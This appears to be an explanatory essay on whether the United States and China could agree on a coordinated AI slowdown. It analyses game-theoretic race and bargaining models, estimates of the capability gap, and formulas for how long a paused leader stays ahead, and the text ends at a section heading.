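# The US–China bargaining problem over AI leads and a coordinated slowdown

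## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the United States is ahead. Many researchers, and some heads of leading AI companies, fear that competition between the two countries pushes both to build powerful systems faster than anyone learns to control them. A loss of control by either could be a catastrophe for both. A coordinated slowdown, in which both governments hold back development at the same time, would give safety research more time to catch up. But the governments would also have to agree on what happens to the American lead. Washington has reasons to refuse terms that let the lead shrink, while Beijing has reasons to refuse terms that preserve it. The bargaining problem is whether there are terms that both would accept and then keep to.

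Slowing down AI development became a prominent proposal in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

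The two governments have so far agreed on much less. After a summit in Washington the same month, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how this will work. Neither agreement limits how capable either country's AI systems may be.

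Either country could in principle slow down alone, but the economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this would leave it exposed to the other's progress, while mutual restraint can benefit both. It is a standard question in game theory why two parties might fail to cooperate even when both would benefit.

### Racing and restraint as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players in this case are two countries, and each chooses either to race, developing AI as fast as it can, or to restrain itself. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) drew up two sets of payoffs for rivals pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive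 work. The first set reflects how advocates of racing see the contest, and the second reflects their own view. Both sets are symmetrical, so the table shows only one country's payoffs. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
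| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains itself and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Both countries race and end with 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. A bare promise of restraint achieves nothing, because each side does better by breaking it. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance through inspections that expose violations and penalties that leave a violator worse off than if it had complied.

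The assurance game, or stag hunt, has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. A country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (5 against 3) and by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable about hunters who can catch a stag together or a small animal each on their own. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the competition between the United States and China resembles this hunt. If they are right, neither government wants to exploit the other's restraint, and each mainly needs to be confident that the other will hold back too.

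Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing three payoffs. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Racing alone and mutual restraint are then equal at 3, and racing still never has a lower payoff than restraint. Restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only when they also raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation reduces the risks of catastrophe and military escalation. Because all of these numbers are judgements, the arithmetic cannot refute a government that thinks the danger is small and the prize large, and so ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma.

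Both versions also leave out the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models it by making one state more likely to win than the other. For some parameter values, this produces a lopsided result that a symmetrical table cannot. The leading country pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the trailing country races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

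### What makes a deal acceptable

The table treats restraint as a single option, but governments would negotiate over its terms, and some terms favour one side. The political scientist James Fearon set out a simple way to analyse such negotiations in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they do not agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player. This is the no-deal payoff, the amount a player expects if talks fail, and a player rejects any deal worth less. Both players prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting, and the set of such splits is the bargaining range.

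Let *p* be the probability that player A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be A's and B's costs of conflict, measured as fractions of the stake. A accepts any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B accepts any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The distance between these limits is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so the costs of conflict create room for a bargain. In the AI case, the alternative to a deal is a race, and its costs include the chance of a catastrophe that would hit both countries. The more dangerous both governments believe the race is, the more deals they should prefer to it.

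A lead changes the range of deals that both sides would accept. If one player in Fearon's example has a 75 per cent chance of winning and the costs stay the same, its no-deal payoff rises to $55 and its rival's falls to $5. Acceptable splits still exist, but they all give the stronger player between $55 and $95, which rules out an equal division. By the same logic, a leader that expects to win an AI race may reject equal terms even if it would gain from some other deal.

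Overconfidence can eliminate the bargaining range. If each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both players that much. A similar problem could arise if the American government expects to pull away and the Chinese government expects to catch up, since at least one of them must be wrong.

Fearon's result also requires that the parties can divide whatever is at stake. Where they cannot, one party may be able to get the other to accept a deal by offering a side payment, such as money, goods or a concession on another issue. Fearon points to the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Chips are an obvious side payment for a deal on AI. Babic and Wong recount that in December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would let China buy Nvidia's H200 processors subject to a 25 per cent fee. Washington could instead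 offer such access in exchange for Chinese restraint on AI.

A commitment problem arises when both parties prefer a deal to no deal, but one of them will later have reason to break or rewrite it and cannot credibly promise not to. Powell (2006) traced several forms of the problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A country that secretly resumed AI development during a slowdown might cause such a shift.

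### Three ways to treat the gap

The capability gap is the difference between what the two countries' best AI systems can do at a given time. A slowdown can freeze the gap, let it close, or let it widen more slowly than a race would. In a hypothetical example, if the best American system scored 100 on some scale of capability and the best Chinese system scored 80, and two more years of racing raised those scores to 160 and 120, the gap would grow from 20 points to 40.

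Under a frozen gap, both countries stop where they are, at 100 and 80. China has the more obvious objection, because it would give up its chance to catch up for as long as the deal lasted. Gan models a pause of this kind, in which both countries stop advancing but continue their safety research. Both gain, because the risk of catastrophe falls while each keeps its share of strategic control. Gan assumes that each country would value a pause this way, which would not be true of a Chinese government that found its present share intolerable.

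A common ceiling caps capability at the same level for both countries. If the ceiling is 100, the United States stops at once and China may continue until it reaches 100. A ceiling of 110 would let both advance for a while, but they would still end up equal. The United States would object to this kind of agreement because it would lose its lead. However, a leader can sometimes be willing to let its rival catch up. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the player behind keeps racing, while the player ahead advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This happens without a treaty, provided the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

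The remaining option is to slow both countries but let the leader keep moving faster. Over the two years, the United States might reach 120 and China 90, a gap of 30. The United States would prefer this to a freeze, but China would probably object to it more strongly, since it would be helping to enforce a deal that left it further behind than it is now. But the deal would also leave China 10 points closer to the frontier than the race would, and in less danger. Whether Beijing sees that as a gain depends on whether it believes the forecast that racing would lead to 160 and 120, or instead expects racing to close the gap.

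The United States may have two different objections to a deal, and a deal that answers one may not answer the other. It may refuse to give up its lead, which rules out a common ceiling but still allows a deal that freezes the gap. It may also refuse to freeze the gap at today's size because it expects to widen it. In the example, an American government that expects a gap of 40 will count a freeze at 20 as a sacrifice, even though China has gained no points. This expectation is plausible because AI systems help with the research that produces better ones, so a country with better systems may advance faster.

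The refusal to freeze the US lead depends less on the lead's present size, which Gan assumes to be six months in a scenario, than on how Washington expects it to change. If American officials came to believe that China would soon catch up anyway, a freeze would preserve an advantage they expected to lose. If Beijing shared that forecast, it would have even more reason to refuse.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026), the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that the two countries' objections create a dilemma for Plan A, an internationally verified slowdown proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Friedman's reading, the plan attracts Beijing by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, but these concessions are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington.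 A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment". Friedman argues that better inspection would not resolve the dilemma, because inspectors can verify compliance but cannot make bad terms worth accepting.

The argument shows why the two ends of the scale are likely to fail, but options between them could still work. Fearon's analysis gives some reason to look there, since a race that both sides consider dangerous ought to leave room for a bargain. Friedman refers to a *decisive* advantage, which is a stronger condition than merely having a lead, and Beijing might tolerate a modest lead even if it would never accept a decisive one. Friedman does not rule out cooperation, and favours starting with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and conditional relief from export controls.

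### Countries as single actors

Discussing what "Washington" or "Beijing" would accept treats each country as one actor with one ranking of outcomes. Most bargaining theory does this, and Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for the subject. Limiting the game to two players simplifies it further, a choice Roussel and colleagues defend by citing how concentrated the necessary computing infrastructure and talent are. Both simplifications make the problem tractable, but they leave out several parties that could block or distort a deal.

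Firms are the most important of these. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. If so, an American company may resist a slowdown because it fears its domestic rivals as much as China. Companies also influence how their government sees the contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and both won lucrative defence contracts in the same period. A government that listens to suppliers who stand to profit from the race may overestimate what it would gain without a deal.

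A US president who wants an agreement also depends on other parts of the state. Friedman points out that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on the property rights of the companies that own the laboratories and data centres, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Any of these bodies may block terms that would serve the country as a whole. The Chinese Communist Party also has its own interests. In Friedman's account, it might fully understand the risks and still prefer less capable AI under its own control to a stronger international system that exposed its research and constrained its military.

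Other governments control part of what the United States and China would be bargaining over. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines needed to produce them. Friedman expects such countries to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. A US–China limit on computing power would depend on these countries' cooperation. Taiwan would have particular reason to ask what else the two had agreed to, because China claims it as its territory.

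## What a lead is and what a pause does to it

The United States and China would have to define the American lead before they could agree to freeze it or let it close. In the earlier example, where the United States scores 100 and China scores 80, the capability gap is 20 points. The calendar lag is the time since the best American system scored 80. The catch-up time is how long China would need to get from 80 to 100 if the United States stopped at 100. A pause that holds one of these measures constant may change another.

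A country can also lead in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. This lead affects how fast the country can advance. A country with slightly weaker models may still lead in deployment by using them in more factories, hospitals and military units.

### How far behind China is

Most evaluators report the gap in months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates a gap of three to 12 months in a report that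 Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) presents to Chinese readers.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with older closed models from American companies on cyberattacks alone. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on this evidence China was gaining.

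News reports often give the capability gap as a percentage difference in scores instead, and the numbers look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent.

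By contrast, in a more recent report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Why the estimates disagree

A gap of 3 per cent and a lag of seven months can describe the same lead. If the best American score on a test rose from 94 to 97 over seven months, a Chinese model that scores 94 today is about 3 per cent and seven months behind. Scores bunch together near a test's maximum, so a small percentage gap can hide differences that harder tasks would expose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the source of the 2.7 per cent figure, warns that benchmarks face growing questions about their reliability.

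The choice of test can even change which country appears to be ahead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. A week later the British and American evaluators published much worse results for Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of these into the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did not do this with any of them. Neither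 result settles the overall lag, because front-end coding is one skill among many and the cyber assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks.

Distillation may explain part of the mismatch. A model trained on another model's answers could pick up the skills those answers display and miss others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the weak cyber results to US science adviser Michael Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. If the allegation is right, some of China's measured progress depends on continued access to American models.

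Evaluators also see only some models. CAISI compares publicly released ones, but a company may keep a stronger model to itself for safety or commercial reasons, or to speed up its own research. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies, the true lag is longer than the published estimate. Comparisons based on open-weight models can overstate the lag, because they leave out any better closed models that Chinese companies have.

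Some disagreement about the size of the lead comes from how it is calculated. A Chinese model rarely performs exactly as well as an earlier American one, so an evaluator has to choose a match. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching the Chinese model to the next stronger American one makes the lag look too short, because the stronger model came out later, while matching it to the next weaker one makes the lag look too long. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's models, although these can hide a sudden change of pace.

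Converting points into months is not straightforward either. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Eight points would equal four months only if the frontier had recently risen much faster than its trend.

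For released models, most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. Negotiators who wanted to agree on a fixed gap would need a more exact estimate from an evaluator that both governments trusted. Washington may be moving away from providing this. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI still published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was incomplete.

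### Compute and deployment

The American advantage in compute is much larger than a few months' lag would suggest. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, and forecast that these shares would hold through 2027. The estimate is old, but Chinese companies were still short of chips in 2026. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that export controls and limited capital were constraining Chinese labs. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in Egypt Independent in June, said that China's domestic chipmakers could not produce enough to make up the shortage. Beijing had also not yet approved imports of Nvidia's H200.

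The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why a fivefold advantage in chips produces only a small lead. First, the American total is split between rival companies. Google, which probably had the most compute, held about 15 per cent of the world's supply, and OpenAI held 5 to 10 per cent. China could narrow the gap by concentrating its chips in one national project. Second, ideas spread between companies and countries through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. Anthropic puts more weight on loopholes in the export controls and on large-scale distillation, though it competes with the Chinese labs and so has a commercial interest in that explanation.

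Analysts disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the Council's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the US lead was holding and the export controls were working. The Bloomberg analysts questioned how long American supremacy would last, given China's rapid gains in early summer.

The United States may have no lead in deployment. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of releasing models openly and deploying them quickly across the economy, while the leading American labs concentrate their spending on frontier models. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) predicted that the spread of AI through the economy would decide which country gained most from it, but could not establish which was ahead.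 China had more patents in many industries, but patents are weak evidence of use. Low prices help Chinese models spread abroad. Huxiu reports that an American think tank found Chinese models on the marketplace OpenRouter up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones. A pause in frontier research would not by itself stop competition in deployment, and China could gain ground there while the capability gap stayed fixed.

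### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Nobody has observed the catch-up time, because neither country has stopped. Gan derives it from a simple model of how a laggard advances. The laggard's own research adds *a* points of capability per month. Learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the laggard's total speed is *a* + δ*G*.

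Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

If the gap is *G*<sub>0</sub> when the leader stops, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*<sub>0</sub> + *a*/δ) e<sup>−δ*t*</sup> − *a*/δ

The laggard has caught up when *G*(*t*) = 0. Solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*<sub>0</sub>/*a*) / δ

The calendar lag is shorter than this. A laggard keeping pace with the leader moves at *a* + δ*G*<sub>0</sub>, so at that speed it would close the gap in *G*<sub>0</sub>/(*a* + δ*G*<sub>0</sub>) months. But once the leader stops, the laggard slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn from the leader. Near the end it advances almost entirely through its own research.

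Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. In the formula above, a catch-up time of twice the lag implies that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the laggard's initial progress. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates as compute grows and AI systems improve, the share is 81 per cent.

If the US scores 100 and China scores 80, then with these values China initially gains about 3.3 points a month, of which only 0.7 comes from its own research. At that rate it would reach 100 in six months. But its gains slow to 1.5 points a month by then, so it is still about 6 points short, and it catches up after 12 months.

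A common ceiling at the current American level would create this situation by agreement. The American lead would then last for the catch-up time, which is a year in Gan's scenario, rather than the six-month calendar lag.

Washington could lengthen China's 12-month catch-up time by slowing China's own research or the diffusion of advances from American labs. Chip controls mainly affect China's research, and better security at American labs reduces diffusion. Gan finds that a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting China's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of such measures.

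### When a slower leader loses its lead

A leader that slows down without stopping may stay ahead indefinitely. Suppose it advances at a steady speed ν. The gap then changes by ν − *a* − δ*G* each month and moves towards the level at which these terms balance:

*G* = (ν − *a*)/δ

If ν is at least as large as *a*, this level is zero or higher and the laggard never overtakes. If ν is smaller than *a*, the laggard overtakes, provided both continue for long enough. To avoid being overtaken, the leader therefore has to match only the laggard's own research, because diffusion stops when the gap closes.

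In the example, the United States would stay ahead as long as it gained about 0.7 points a month, a fifth of its original speed. But it could stay ahead and still lose some of its lead. If it halved its speed to 1.7 points a month, the gap would shrink from 20 points towards 7.5, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 6.8.

Gan's full model gives the same pattern in terms of compute. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on making its systems more capable. It could cut that share to as low as about 0.86 per cent without falling behind, partly because the model assumes research speed rises only with the square root of compute. At 0.5 per cent, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. But even at about 0.86 per cent, the laggard ends up so close that the leader has almost no time to react if something goes wrong.

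### Why a frozen gap is not a frozen lead

A mutual pause freezes the capability gap but not the supply of chips and data centres. Gan assumes that both countries keep building them and that compute doubles every six months, which doubles potential research speed every year. A laggard that resumed development after a one-year pause would start from the same score as before, but with twice the potential research speed.

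The simple formula captures most of the effect. Doubling *a* reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling *a* again reduces the time to 5.1. Catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because extra chips do not speed up diffusion. In Gan's full model, the catch-up time is 8.6 months after a one-year mutual pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

Benchmarks would not show the change, because the United States would still be 20 points ahead after two years. But it would have less than half as long to discover and respond to a Chinese breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to development. Gan's analysis of whether an agreement can survive starts from this shrinking interval. In this model, the interval would not shrink if the agreement also stopped the growth of compute.

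The United States could be overtaken during a pause and still win the race. Gan considers a laggard that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause while the leader waits until the end. The laggard passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once in front, the laggard has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The shrinking catch-up time is therefore most serious if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

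### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan states that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and, at full speed, ends 18 months later with systems better than any human scientist. Stretching that period to 36 months only raises the catch-up time after two years of pause from 5.7 months to 5.8.

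The lag matters more. Gan tries lags of four and eight months, the range of most recent estimates, and keeps the catch-up time at 12 months, so the share of progress that comes from diffusion has to change. One can also hold that share at 80 per cent and let the catch-up time change in proportion to the lag, since their ratio in the formula depends only on the share.

| Calendar lag | Share of progress from diffusion, if catching up takes 12 months | Catch-up time, if diffusion supplies 80 per cent |
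|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | about 8 months |
| 6 months | 80% | about 12 months |
| 8 months | 58% | about 16 months |

The last column is more useful to a government deciding whether it can risk stopping. The conversion doubles the uncertainty about the lag, so if two evaluators differ by four months on the lag, they differ by eight months on how long the United States could halt.

China's own research speed is probably the weakest part of the calibration. Gan's baseline gives the laggard the research capacity that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would provide. The AI Futures Project puts China's share of the world's chips at 15 per cent and America's at 75 per cent, which would give China 20 per cent of the American total. The two figures measure different things, because not all of those chips are used for research and the American ones are spread over several companies. But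 the difference is large enough to matter, and Gan also calculates the catch-up time for stronger laggards, with a starting lag of six months in each case.

| Laggard's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (baseline) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
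| 42% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Under the square-root rule, a laggard with a fifth of the leader's compute would do research at about 45 per cent of the leader's speed, slightly beyond the third row. The US lead would then be less than eight months at the start of a mutual pause and less than three months after two years. Any advanced chips Washington sold to Beijing in exchange for restraint would move China further down the table.

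## When both countries would gain from slowing down

The shrinking catch-up time matters only if Washington and Beijing both want a slowdown. Among company heads, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which is the preference of a player in an assurance game. Governments may not share this preference. Formal models of the race show what a government would have to believe to share it, and why economists disagree about whether danger restrains a race at all.

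### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. The model appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and much of the later work starts from it. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

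A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster in this model, mainly because it can reveal a close race. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both know everything. When everything is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of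 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A team that is 1 or more ahead takes every precaution.

A later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualified the finding. It modelled states developing a dangerous military technology and found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. By this reasoning, the American government would have more reason to skimp on safety if it read of a 3 per cent gap than if it read of an eight-month lag, even if both figures described the same lead.

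The teams in the 2013 model can choose how carefully to race, but they cannot stop. The model therefore shows why a close race is dangerous, but not whether the teams would agree to end it.

### How costly a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues model two states choosing between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses proceeds more slowly and with full safety, but can still eventually win the contest.

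The choice of whether to slow down depends on four variables. The first is the capability gap, which sets each country's chance of winning. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where losing does no harm, to 1, where the winner gets everything. The third is the harm from losing control of AI, *C*, which is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1. The fourth is σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

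Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let *s* be the safety level of a racing country, here 0.85. Racing against a country that pauses brings a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If the rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) *Q* − 1

If the rival races, the country does better by pausing when

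*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] (e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) *Q* − 1

With a winner-take-all prize (*W* = 1) and fairly low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these minimum costs of catastrophe:

| Choice | Leader's chance of winning is 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.3 | any cost |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
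| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.8 | 16.8 |

When the two countries are equally likely to win, a mutual pause is stable once both think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. But a mutual race is also stable until that ratio reaches 8.9, so the countries need to trust each other. If one country has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the laggard will not join a pause until the ratio reaches 2.9. Above 3.9, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. With a larger lead, the countries must therefore fear catastrophe more before both will pause, but they need less trust in each other.

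In the model, when the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The laggard is easier to persuade to slow down if losing is less terrible or the technology is less certain. If the leader starts with a 75 per cent chance of winning, reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 2.9 to 1.7. Doubling σ to 0.2 with the same gap lowers it to 1.2, partly because the leader's advantage then matters less.

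Goldstein and Salib (2025) also argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close contest strengthens the case for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel. The argument fits the 2013 model, since a close race is more dangerous and so more worth calling off. Goldstein and Salib allow for an exception if each further step ahead is worth more than the last, as it might be once AI speeds up AI research. The leading country would then have more reason to race the further ahead it gets.

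Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did. They point to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and to the safety institutes that followed. These steps show concern, but they do not show that either the US or the Chinese government thinks a catastrophe would be two or three times as bad as victory would be good.

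### Why shared danger may not deter

Fear of catastrophe might also fail to slow the race at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

Suppose the prize adds 100 to a state's payoff, a catastrophe subtracts 500 and deployment subtracts 10. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −100, because the state that waits bears the same risk and wins nothing. A rational state therefore deploys first even though it expects a loss. If a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 instead, the two values fall to −130 and −200. The difference is still 70, so the greater danger does not change the choice.

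Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 12.5, where deploying first starts to beat waiting, to 137.5, where deploying first starts to have a positive expected value. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 262.5. In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

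The result depends on Tan's assumptions that the race is already under way and that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both states could instead halt together and keep the status quo, worth 0, neither would want to deploy alone for −30. The game would then be an assurance game throughout the suicide region, since a state there always expects a loss from deploying. A worse catastrophe therefore also widens the range of cases in which neither state would have a reason to leave a joint halt once it was established.

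A state has more reason to go first if it distrusts its rival's competence. If it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's only 70 per cent, waiting is worth −150 in the first example and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the advantage reaches 170. Tan calls the part of the advantage that comes from this distrust the "saviour premium". The state most afraid of a catastrophe may then be in the greatest hurry, provided it also thinks its rival is careless.

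*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also supports the finding that a race can continue at an expected loss. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

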